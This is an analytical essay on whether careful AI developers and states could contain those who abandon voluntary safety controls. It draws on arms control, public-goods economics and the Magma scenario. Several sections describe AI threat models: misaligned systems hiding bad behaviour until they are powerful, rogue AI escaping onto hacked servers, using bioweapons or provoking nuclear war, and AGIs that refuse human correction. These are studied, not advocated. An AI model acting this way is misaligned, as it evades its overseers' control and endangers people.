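# Can a careful majority contain a minority that abandons voluntary safety controls?

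## The argument and the assumptions it needs

Many frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which build models at or near the highest level of capability, apply voluntary safety controls. These are measures that no law requires, such as a pledge to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. They take time and money, and competitors are free to skip them, so any plan that relies on them has to deal with developers who do. A common answer is that if most companies and governments are careful, they hold most of the money, computing power and legal authority, and together they should be able to stop the few who are not careful, or at least limit the damage.

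A careful actor, in this argument, is a company or state that takes on safety controls and keeps to them at some cost to itself. A defector never adopts the controls, drops them, or breaks them in secret. Containment is what careful actors try to do about a defector. (AI engineers also use the word for sealing off a model in a test environment, which is a separate subject.)

### Two meanings of containment

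*Racing through a minefield* (Holden Karnofsky, December 2022) states the argument compactly. It starts from the premise that AI systems able to automate most scientific and technical work could arrive this century, and that they might be misaligned, pursuing aims their builders never intended. Misalignment could also be hard to see, because training a system out of bad behaviour may only teach it to hide that behaviour until it has the power to act. A developer close to building such a system could cause a catastrophe by moving fast, but moving slowly could let someone less cautious build it first. Karnofsky hopes that, at any given time, the cautious actors together will have the power to "contain" the incautious ones.

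He means stopping the incautious from deploying misaligned systems, or the very different task of stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe, or both.

Somebody can prevent deployment only if they find the project beforehand and have some leverage over the people running it. Karnofsky imagines company pledges developing into regulation and treaties, and eventually states watching for projects that use huge amounts of computing power and disclose nothing about their safety practices. He compares this with the way the United States watches for other states' nuclear weapons programmes, and he expects the same range of responses, from threats of sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes.

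Careful actors can prevent harm by making the rest of the world harder to harm. Their AI systems find and patch security holes, so a hostile system has fewer to exploit. A misaligned system also has more trouble making money or gaining allies when it must compete with safe systems of similar power. These defences work even if nobody has identified the defector. But they have to hold after the dangerous system already exists, and they only work if careful actors have powerful systems of their own in use. Karnofsky thinks that if careful actors gave up AI development altogether, the least careful would probably end up with the most powerful systems.

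### Five assumptions

For containment to succeed in either sense, most or all of the following have to be true:

1. The careful actors are stronger than the defectors.
2. They see the defection.
3. Their response comes in time.
4. They can block the harm, or reverse it afterwards.
5. Their coalition holds while others cheat.

A majority by headcount is not automatically stronger, but a majority by resources would be under a principle that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The idea carries over fairly naturally to careful and careless developers. If careful actors hold 99% of the resources, they can split into 99 groups, each the size of the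 defector and using the defector's methods, and expect to finish with about 99% of the influence.

Wei Dai objected in the comments on the post that an AI which defers to its users will also act on their mistakes, including a failure to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The 99 groups also keep their share only if the defector cannot destroy them, and a hidden project with an unstoppable weapon could do that without matching their resources.

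Much depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to cause a harm with those needed to prevent it. Suppose that blocking an attack takes a hundred times the resources of mounting one. If a defector spends 1% of the world's resources on attacks, the careful majority needs 100% to block them but has only 99%. Reversing what a defector has done may be no easier. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run and alter it, nobody can recall it.

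Some arms-control specialists consider enforcement a bigger problem than detection, though detection gets much of the attention. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, argue that enforcement is both harder and more important than verification for a world without nuclear weapons. A working paper from Deep Cuts, an arms-control research project, describes the response to violations as probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) offers a reason. Raising the matter will usually fix an accidental violation, but a deliberate violator will comply again only if it sees that the violation does it more harm than good, and outsiders do not know how it weighed the two in the first place.

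The coalition's members do the work of providing safety that benefits everyone, including defectors. Economists call a benefit shared this way a public good, and benefiting without contributing is called free riding. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains why threats against free riders weaken as a group grows. A threat has to be severe enough to change the free rider's mind, and it has to be credible, meaning that the others would be better off carrying it out. The obvious threat is to stop contributing as well. Two countries that share a polluted lake can credibly make that threat to each other. In a large group, members who withdraw their efforts mostly hurt themselves, and the free rider knows this. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions,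 other countries were willing to implement it anyway.

Careful AI companies that responded to one defector by dropping their own safety tests would add to the danger they wanted to reduce. They need a different penalty, such as cutting off the defector's supplies, and imposing it must leave them better off than tolerating the defection.

### The timing condition

In arms control, the United States has in the past deemed a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond and offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. This standard does not require detecting every violation, or detecting violations immediately. An article in the December 2009 issue of The Foreign Service Journal uses a similar test, which is whether the parties can apply remedies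 soon enough to reverse the damage.

Written out for a defecting AI project, the condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{attribute}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Time is measured from the first detectable sign of defection, so the right-hand side is the response window, the time between that sign and serious harm. Attribution has its own term because people may detect a sign of dangerous work before they know whom to stop.

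In an invented example, analysts need four months to notice a suspicious build-up of chips and two more to establish whose it is, and governments then need six months to agree on a response and carry it out, for a total of twelve months. If the response window is eighteen months, the careful actors have six months to spare. If it is seven months, they fail. Even if analysts noticed the build-up on the first day, attribution and response would still take eight months, so spending on surveillance would be wasted unless governments also decided faster.

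Secrecy affects the other side of the inequality. A defector who hides well delays the first detectable sign, so part of the window has passed before anyone knows to respond. For example, Chinese authorities concealed the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, as Barrett recounts in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. This kept other countries from preparing, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world.

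This condition mostly doesn't apply to defences that are already in place. A patch that careful actors installed last year, for example, has a response time of zero. The condition matters most for efforts to prevent deployment and for defences that people have to improvise after the harm has begun.

### How often one defector gets through

Karnofsky says the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe powerful AI system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because so many players might try to build one without the extra effort. Basic probability shows how much the number of players matters.

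Let there be *N* actors. Each defects with probability *p*, and careful actors contain each defection with probability *c*. A given actor causes an uncontained defection only if it defects and containment also fails, which has probability *p*(1 − *c*). If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that none of the *N* gets through is (1 − *p*(1 − *c*)) multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance that at least one does is

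$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-c)\bigr)^N$$

The table gives the results when each actor has a 5% chance of defecting.

| Share of defections contained (*c*) | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 72% | 7% | 25% | 76% |
| 98% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

In the column for twenty actors, each is 95% likely to behave, but without containment the odds are nearly two to one that at least one defects. The 72% containment rate in the next row comes from detecting 90% of defections and responding successfully to 80% of those detected. Even at that rate, the chance of an uncontained defection is about one in four. Getting the risk below 1% takes a containment rate of about 99%, so detection and response must each succeed about 99.5% of the time. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the harm. It would be excellent for a leaked product, but many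 people would call it intolerable for a global catastrophe, particularly if 5% is the chance of defecting in a single year, because annual risks accumulate. A 2% annual risk, for example, adds up to about 18% over a decade.

When the risk is small, it is close to *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*), so halving the number of capable actors, their inclination to defect or the failure rate of containment roughly halves it. These quantities also affect each other. The peace research institute SIPRI lists deterrence, through a credible threat of discovery, as one of the two fundamental purposes of treaty verification. Good detection therefore lowers *p* as well as raising *c*. If the prospect of discovery cut *p* from 5% to 2.5%, the risk in the 72% row for twenty actors would fall from 25% to 13% with no improvement in the response.

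The formula's weakest assumption is that developers defect independently. AI developers watch the same rivals, answer to similar investors and read the same news, so whatever tempts one to drop its controls is likely to tempt others at the same time. In the extreme case, all twenty defect together with probability 5% and otherwise none does. The chance of any defection falls from 64% to 5%, but when defection happens, no careful actor remains to contain it, so *c* is zero and the chance of an uncontained defection is the full 5%.

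A milder version may be more realistic. Suppose that in one year out of ten a shock, perhaps a war scare or a rival's breakthrough, gives every actor a 50% chance of defecting, and that nobody defects in the other nine. Each actor's average yearly chance of defecting is still 5%. If careful actors could contain 98% of defections even during the shock, the yearly risk would be about 2%, much as before. But during the shock about half of the careful actors defect, and the rest have to contain about ten defectors at once. If containment falls to 72% under that strain, the yearly risk rises to between 9% and 10%. A containment rate measured against single defectors in quiet years is therefore the wrong one to use in the formula.

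### Defection in good faith

Honest disagreement can account for *p* even if no one is greedy or reckless, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can undertake an initiative alone. Each agent estimates the initiative's value with some random error. A harmful initiative will go ahead if even one agent overestimates its value enough, so the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group. This problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, tends to get worse as the group grows, because the highest estimate is likely to be higher.

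One of the paper's examples is the Australian landowner Thomas Austin. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have released rabbits into the countryside. Austin did so in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the initiative's true value is −1, each agent has about a 16% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about half with four agents and 97% with twenty. These chances come from the formula above with containment set to zero. On the same assumptions, a *p* of 5% means the initiative's true value is about −1.6, so one well-meaning agent in twenty would still misjudge a clearly bad initiative.

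A company that defects by releasing a dangerous model may therefore sincerely believe that the model is safe, or that the world is better off with it. The careful majority might be able to persuade such a company with evidence, which is far easier than coercion.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They might pool their information, demand a higher estimate before acting, or accept a majority vote. But the principle removes the curse only if all the agents follow it. Suppose nineteen of the twenty agents defer to a vote and one acts on its own judgement. The careful majority then cuts the risk of the harmful act from 97% to about 16%, a large reduction that still leaves a substantial risk.

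The opposite of the curse matters just as much here. If any single member can block a joint action, the most pessimistic member decides, and too little gets done. Bostrom and colleagues cite the vetoes of the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. A coalition that wants to contain a defector has to choose which of these two errors to risk. Suppose twenty members must all agree before anyone acts, and each has an independent 5% chance of honestly judging the response unwise. The response then goes ahead only 36% of the time. If any one member may act alone, the curse returns, and sooner or later somebody sanctions or attacks a harmless project.

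How seriously to take the curse is disputed. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right, and the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue against them. A discussion under another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, takes up the narrower point that the agents in the basic model are naive because they learn nothing from what others do. An agent who sees nineteen capable peers holding back has some evidence that holding back is wise. That should reduce honest mistakes among AI developers who can see each other's choices. It will do little about a developer who expects to profit, and nothing about one who does not know that the others considered the same step and declined.

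### When the size of the majority matters

Whether 95% participation is nearly as good as 100% depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it may instead equal the smallest contribution or the largest.

The benefit of cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total cut across all countries. A tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so a large majority achieves most of what full participation would. The main complication in Barrett's account for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods is leakage, which happens when countries that cut pollution raise their own industries' costs and some production moves to countries that do not. Eradicating a disease depends on the smallest contribution, because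 if the disease survives in one country, the efforts of all the others have not eradicated it. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine depends on the largest contribution. An American charity paid for the research behind both main vaccines, which the whole world uses, and failed attempts in other countries would not have changed that result.

If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, then avoiding such systems is a weakest-link good, meaning that safety depends on the worst effort. A careful majority of 95% then helps only through what it can do about the other 5%. Containment is meant to make safety depend on the best effort or the total effort instead, so that the strong can make up for the weak. Parts of containment do seem to work this way. Only one intelligence service needs to find a hidden project, provided it tells the others, and only one laboratory needs to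 invent a defence. But installing the defence still depends on the weakest effort, because attackers look for systems that nobody has patched.

Barrett treats defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good. He expects each country to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because it receives only a fraction of the global benefit of preventing an attack and cannot count on the others to prevent one. Careful AI developers and states could well do the same, putting more effort into protecting their own systems and less into the shared work of finding and stopping dangerous projects.

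In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as theory predicted. People contribute when they can see that their own failure would make everyone fail, and they hold back when someone else might do the whole job. This is a problem for containment, which moves the burden from the first situation towards the second.

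Smallpox eradication is an encouraging case because the world fully supplied a weakest-link good. International assistance of about $100 million helped poorer countries eliminate the disease, and eradication has been worth roughly $1.35 billion a year. But the official history that Barrett cites describes the margin between success and failure as narrow, and the incentives were unusually favorable. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a very strong reason to finish, because it could then stop vaccinating too. With AI, the last holdout's incentive probably points the other way, since it gains more by going ahead the more its rivals hold back. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* has separate chapters on single best efforts, weakest links, aggregate efforts and "mutual restraint", which covers agreements on what states ought not to do. Voluntary AI controls are at least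 partly a problem of mutual restraint. Money and technical help can bring in a country that is too poor to vaccinate, but a developer that can comply and would rather not is a harder case, because the careful majority has to change what that developer stands to gain.

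## The dispute over using safe AI to stop dangerous AI

Karnofsky explored the hope of containment through an imagined case, also published in 2022. In it, a leading AI company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, expects to be able to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within a year. Magma probably has between six months and two years before anyone else could deploy a comparable system. Its partner is IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency that tracks such projects and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA might be a nonprofit that companies voluntarily allow to monitor them, or a treaty body with legal powers.

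Karnofsky's scenario favors the careful side. Magma is ahead and has time to spare, and he assumes that it and IAIA are both competent, well-meaning and on good terms. If containment runs into trouble even under these conditions, it will probably do worse with less careful leaders.

### What Magma and IAIA would do

At first, nobody has AI that is both powerful and safe. Magma works mostly on preventing misalignment. It also guards its model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. It offers rivals mergers or shares in Magma so that they gain less from racing.

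IAIA meanwhile assesses the threat by trying to learn how close every major project is to transformative AI and what safety tests each one runs. It can publicly criticise a careless company or endorse a careful one, and an endorsement might help the company recruit staff or rent compute. It could also order a project to close if it had legal backing.

Both share information selectively. Magma can tell everyone about a security hole that needs patching, but it should show only careful developers a result that would also help someone build a stronger model. Many findings could help with both security and building stronger models, and Karnofsky leaves open how to decide which developers count as careful.

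Once Magma has a powerful system it trusts, it can use copies defensively, to patch security holes, compete with dangerous systems for money, and watch for signs of hostile AI. The copies also help align the next, stronger generation, because Magma's safe systems have to stay ahead of everyone else's. IAIA could use them to check that developers follow the rules, and might restrict the best products to states that accept its monitoring.

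| Step | Does it stop a defector from deploying? | Does it limit the damage afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Magma aligns its own systems | No | Only by making safe defensive AI possible |
| Magma secures its weights | Only a defector who needs a stolen copy | No |
| Magma shares safety methods and evidence of danger | Only a developer willing to change course | Partly, if people use it to close security holes |
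| Magma offers deals and mergers | Only a rival who accepts | No |
| IAIA monitors projects and closes dangerous ones | Yes, where it has the legal power | No |
| Magma and IAIA deploy safe AI for defence | Not directly | Yes |
| Governments use cyberattacks or military force | Yes, if they find the project in time | No |

Only IAIA's legal powers and government force can stop a developer who is determined to go ahead. Magma's technology may help with monitoring, but the authority has to come from states. Nearly everything Magma does alone either needs that developer's consent or limits the harm afterward.

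Karnofsky sees several ways this could go wrong. Alignment methods may stop working as systems get stronger, careless developers may invest more and pull ahead, or dangerous AI may do catastrophic damage even when safe AI has several times its resources. In any of these cases, he would want IAIA to urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by whatever means necessary. He even considers Magma deploying a system that might be catastrophically misaligned, because others are about to deploy something worse. He wants this to be a last resort, since a company in that position will be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, with the careful company as the one most optimistic about the benefits of acting.

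Two forecasters later estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI in this scenario at 25% and 56%. These are personal judgements, but even the higher estimate is only slightly better than even odds for a careful company with a lead.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

The value of Magma's defensive AI depends on the offence-defence balance. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described this balance in terms of how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If less than a dollar is enough, states can protect themselves cheaply and have little reason to strike first. If it takes more than a dollar, striking first becomes tempting, and states that fear an attack may start the war themselves.

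Jervis also asked whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress is easy to recognise as defensive because it can't be used to invade. But an AI system that finds security holes for Magma to patch could also be used to break into a rival's computers, so the rival has some reason to fear Magma's defences.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that a technology's balance between offence and defence can change as both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

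In a ground war between tiny armies, the defender cannot guard the whole border, so adding a few soldiers to each side mostly helps the attacker, who can send them through a gap. Once the armies are large enough for the defender to cover the whole border, further growth helps the defender.

An invented example shows how the same thing can happen with software. A program has ten security holes. The attacker and the defender search independently, and each has the same chance *q* of finding any particular hole. The defender patches every hole it finds, so the attacker gets in only by finding at least one that the defender missed:

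$$P(\text{break-in}) = 1 - \bigl(1 - q(1-q)\bigr)^{10}$$

The chance of a break-in is about 10% when each side finds 1% of the holes, 61% when each finds 10%, and 94% when each finds half. It then falls to 61% when each finds 90%, and to about 10% when each finds 99%. If AI makes everyone better at finding holes, the world could become more dangerous before it becomes safer.

A careful majority can use its greater resources to get through the dangerous period sooner. If an attacker finds half the security holes but the defender finds 99%, the chance of a break-in is only about 5%. Using early access to a model for defense relies on this kind of head start.

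The optimistic scenario depends on software having a limited number of security flaws and on people installing the patches. Every software update can add new flaws, and hospitals and power companies run old systems for years. In the comments on *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan that also follows a company called Magma, one reader doubted that a safety-minded developer could win much of the market for products like electricity grid software. If that is right, the grid could remain open to attack even if Magma's product were excellent.

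### Cyber, biological and physical attack

Cyber defence is probably the best case for Magma. Copying a patch costs almost nothing, and a defender can test it before an attack.

Biological defence looks much harder. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio rejects the claim that good AIs will beat bad ones because there are more good people. A rogue AI could choose the form of attack that gives it the largest advantage. He thinks bioweapons are a prime candidate because an attacker can develop one quietly and release it all at once. The disease then spreads exponentially while defenders look for a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided these weapons, partly because a germ can infect the side that released it, but that risk would not deter an AI that wants to eliminate humanity.

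Protecting people from a new germ takes longer than patching software. A careful majority with a hundred times as many laboratories as the attacker might design a vaccine within days, but it would still need to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. General defences, such as systems that clean indoor air, avoid part of this delay because they work against unidentified germs, but people have to install them beforehand.

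In physical conflict, either attackers or defenders can have the advantage. Greater numbers help a defender guard a border in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but nuclear states have never found a reliable way to block a large missile attack, so they rely on the threat of retaliation. That threat might not deter a rogue AI with no territory or population. The AI might not need its own missiles either. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is especially concerned about an AI that provokes a nuclear war between states. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. An AGI that provoked such a war would do its damage with existing arsenals and need very few resources of its own.

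A defender that does well in most of these fields can still lose. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) recommend stacking several imperfect defences, so that one can stop attacks that get past another. But they point out that this fails if winning in a single field is enough for a takeover. If defence has an independent 95% chance of holding in each of three fields, its chance of holding in all three is only about 86%.

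Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks people can deliberately improve these odds. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, an approach he calls d/acc. His examples include air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines and more secure software. The approach also has political appeal because people who can protect themselves have less need for a central authority strong enough to police everyone, an authority Buterin sees as a danger too.

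In 2025 he also criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with bioweapons, for assuming that the leading AI's capabilities would grow rapidly while everyone else's defences stayed about the same. He argued that a world able to design such weapons should also have much better medicine and ways of detecting outbreaks.

This is a fair complaint about many disaster stories, and it fits Magma's plan of spreading defensive tools early, but its weak point is speed. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, replied to Buterin's general case in a comment on Barten and Martin's post. He expects such defences to work against AGI, but not against an AI that can invent and plan at a superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap that provides months to years of extra safety, which he says could be crucial. If it is, Buterin's programme is worth carrying out even if Herd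 is right about its limits.

### Defenders who hold back

Byrnes does not think that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society will solve the problem. This is partly because he considers the technology unfavourable, and partly because he expects people not to trust their good AGIs enough to let them do what defence requires.

Distrust would often be reasonable, since misalignment can be hard to detect. Even if Magma's staff were 90% sure that their system was safe, they would be reckless to give it unrestricted access to the internet. But if people must approve each defensive step, the defence is limited to human speed, while an escaped AI can act faster because it needs no approval.

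However, an AI needs very little freedom to do some defensive work. It can write a patch, for example, that an engineer inspects and tests before installing. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), argues that in almost every area of research, checking work is much easier than producing it. If that holds for AI's work, owners who distrust a system can still get a lot of protection from it while tightly restricting it. Checking helps less during a live attack, when there may be no time for it.

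Christiano has said that aligned AI should run factories, write software and manage armies about as well as unaligned AI does, so that people could hold their own against a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely. Every restriction that slows the careful majority's systems offsets some of its advantage in numbers.

The law restricts defenders too. Barten and Martin compare defensive AI with existing kinds of protection:

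- A private security firm can guard its clients' computers but has few legal options outside them.
- Police can act only on their own territory and once somebody breaks the law.
- An army can act abroad, but the other country may treat this as an act of war.

A hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked servers and pay people with stolen money. It might also gain power legally, for example by manipulation, and then the police would have no grounds to stop it. Defenders cannot always count on help from the AI's owner, because the owner may see no threat or may want the AI to take over.

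Barten and Martin mention that defenders gain money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities by obeying the law. Governments could also pass emergency laws that let defensive AI do more, though those laws might threaten people's freedom and would be hard to pass before the public understood the danger. Barten and Martin are unsure which side has the overall advantage, which seems right given that nobody has yet seen a contest of this kind.

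Byrnes is more pessimistic. The remaining options he sees are to use force to prevent anyone from building AGI, to rely on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or to build a massive defence system after an AGI has caused a disaster. He does not think any of them is likely.

### One decisive act, or many smaller ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is more pessimistic about companies in Magma's position. He expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, because suitable chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better methods. Even if all the powerful actors held back, a weaker one could eventually do it unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Building a safe AI with modest abilities wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't stop the next developer from building a dangerous one six months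 later.

He concludes that whoever gets there first must carry out a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents everyone else from building unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed. He also thinks no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, because any AI strong enough to stop everyone else would be strong enough to kill everyone if its alignment failed. If he is right, Magma would have to take its greatest risk with its first powerful system.

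Christiano replies that no single act has to be pivotal. He argues that aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and producing convincing evidence of the danger. It can also take up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. He adds that a company strong enough to control everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see this as a threat to their existence and respond forcefully.

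In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch objects that planning to shut down rivals by force harms an AI developer long before it acts. He predicts that the developer will alienate possible partners, distrust its own new staff and feel pressure to strike early, and that rivals who learn of the plan will race harder. He accepts that humanity may need ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan to build them. He says developers can instead demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who can help bring in regulation. Magma and IAIA divide the work in roughly this way. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", a term that leaves open whether the defence is one large action or many smaller ones.

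Even a company or state with overwhelming power might not use it. One example, from an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani about AI and nuclear deterrence, is the United States, which did not use its temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons to conquer the world. Political and moral limits were part of the reason. But this restraint did not contain the Soviet Union, which ended the monopoly by testing a bomb in 1949.

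Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about how suddenly AI will become overwhelming. If AI improves gradually over several years, safe AI can strengthen defences step by step and governments have time to react. Christiano expects gradual improvement, but he also sees a real chance that the world will go from large AI effects to being unrecognisable within months. In that case, many small measures might not add up to enough protection in time. Yudkowsky's alternative is hardly more reassuring, because he says nobody knows how to align the system that would carry it out.

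### If many people hold safe AI

Herd asks whether it would be enough for everyone to solve alignment. He expects the first AGIs to follow their operators' instructions, because such AGIs are easier to build than ones with good values of their own and the people in charge like having power. He doubts that any of these AGIs will carry out a pivotal act. He argues that an early AGI could not melt the world's chips, and that using cyberattacks to sabotage rival projects might fail or start a nuclear war. He therefore expects the number of AGIs to grow until somebody tells one to hide, improve itself and take over. If the first to attack wins, each owner has a reason to attack first.

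A commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's post. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and keep them subdued, that attack is a successful pivotal act, so pivotal acts cannot be so difficult. If nobody can keep the others subdued, striking first does not win. Another reader replied that a pivotal act can be possible but bloody, and that people may put it off until it would be even bloodier. The careful owners may therefore have the power to stop proliferation but not use it, while someone more ruthless does.

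Others in the discussion suggested that superhuman AI advisers would warn their owners against a ruinous fight and find a cooperative alternative. That might restrain owners who want to avoid disaster, but would not restrain one who expects to win. After the discussion, Herd thought the world might survive a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. He takes some encouragement from the fact that nine states now have nuclear weapons and have not destroyed one another. He hopes the first governments to deal with superhuman AI will be frightened enough to ban further development and share the benefits widely.

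Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, which would mean a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If people could set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary household materials, and only one in a million wanted to, a world of eight billion would have about 8,000 such people. Cities would be destroyed even though the other 99.9999% had almost all the money and weapons.

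Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation of this kind extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global governance. He claims only that nobody should be confident this is false. Stopping every would-be bomber might take constant surveillance of everyone, which he acknowledges could help a tyrant.

For AI, the hypothesis matters most if building a dangerous system becomes cheap. As long as building one takes a huge data centre, IAIA might have a few dozen projects to watch. If better methods let thousands of groups afford one, monitoring them all becomes far harder, and even a very high containment rate will let some through. Magma could use its lead to prepare for that, but it would have to finish before costs fell too far.

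### Whether careless developers can keep up

This would matter less if reckless companies were also bad at building AI. A company that ignores safety might be sloppy in other ways and fall behind, leaving careful companies with a growing lead.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that cutting corners saves time and money. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about and downplayed flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in competitive industries. For an example in AI, they cite a July 2025 headline about xAI winning a US Defense Department contract while its most advanced chatbot was still calling itself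 Adolf Hitler.

These examples show that carelessness does not reliably ruin a company, but not how often it does, since a careless firm that failed early would not be famous enough to make the list. But the argument for containment holds only if every dangerous developer is incompetent, so a few competent exceptions are enough to refute it.

A more plausible version is that safety will be profitable because customers will prefer AI they can trust. The idea came up in a forum discussion about whether one project or several should develop AGI. One participant argued that "one bad apple spoils the bunch", and another replied that one good apple might save it. A single responsible company could find and share an alignment method that works for stronger systems, or produce solid evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. It could also show that careful development is commercially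 viable, which would leave other companies without an excuse.

The sceptic thought that these achievements, if they happened, would have about a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. He doubted that a company would give its rivals such valuable secrets, and he expected evidence alone to gain perhaps one to three years unless governments acted on it. When the two later compared their views, he had become more doubtful that customers would insist on safety, because he and many others had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied to them.

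The person who defended using safe AI to stop dangerous AI thought safe AI would win by a large margin at the capability levels of the time and for a few years after, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. One company's safety discovery can help every developer willing to use it, but once such weapons are within reach, a single developer who won't use it may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

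## Illegal CFC-11 emissions: a defection found and ended

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has already faced a hidden defection. Countries agreed under the treaty to end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Manufacturers once used these chemicals widely in insulating foam, refrigerators and aerosol sprays, but CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, which destroys the ozone that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. A few years after the deadline, somebody was making one of them, CFC-11, again without reporting it. Most of this production had apparently stopped by the end of 2019.

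### Detecting production from the air

Scientists did not have to visit a factory to notice the illegal emissions. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, long enough for winds to spread it around the world, so a few remote stations can track the total. Some emissions were bound to continue after the ban because old foam and refrigerators leak the gas for decades. Scientists call the gas still held in these products the bank, and they expected its leaks to shrink as it emptied.

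Montzka told the Associated Press (2018) that nature removes about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Anyone who knows the removal rate and the change in the total can work out what is coming in:

$$\text{emissions} = \frac{\text{amount in the air}}{\text{lifetime}} - \text{yearly fall in that amount}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the air holds 5,000 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes) and that the gas has an atmospheric lifetime of 50 years, so natural processes destroy 100 gigagrams a year. If the total falls by 45 gigagrams in a year, emissions must be 55. If the fall slows to 30, emissions must have risen to 70. The total shrinks in both cases, so the only sign of the extra emissions is that it shrinks more slowly than expected.

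That clue came from measurements by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the gas's atmospheric concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and about half as fast afterwards. The paper estimated that emissions rose from an average of 54 ± 3 gigagrams a year before the change to 67 ± 3 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams, or about 25%. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The increase was only about 4% of the late-1980s peak in emissions, so atmospheric measurements can detect fairly small violations.

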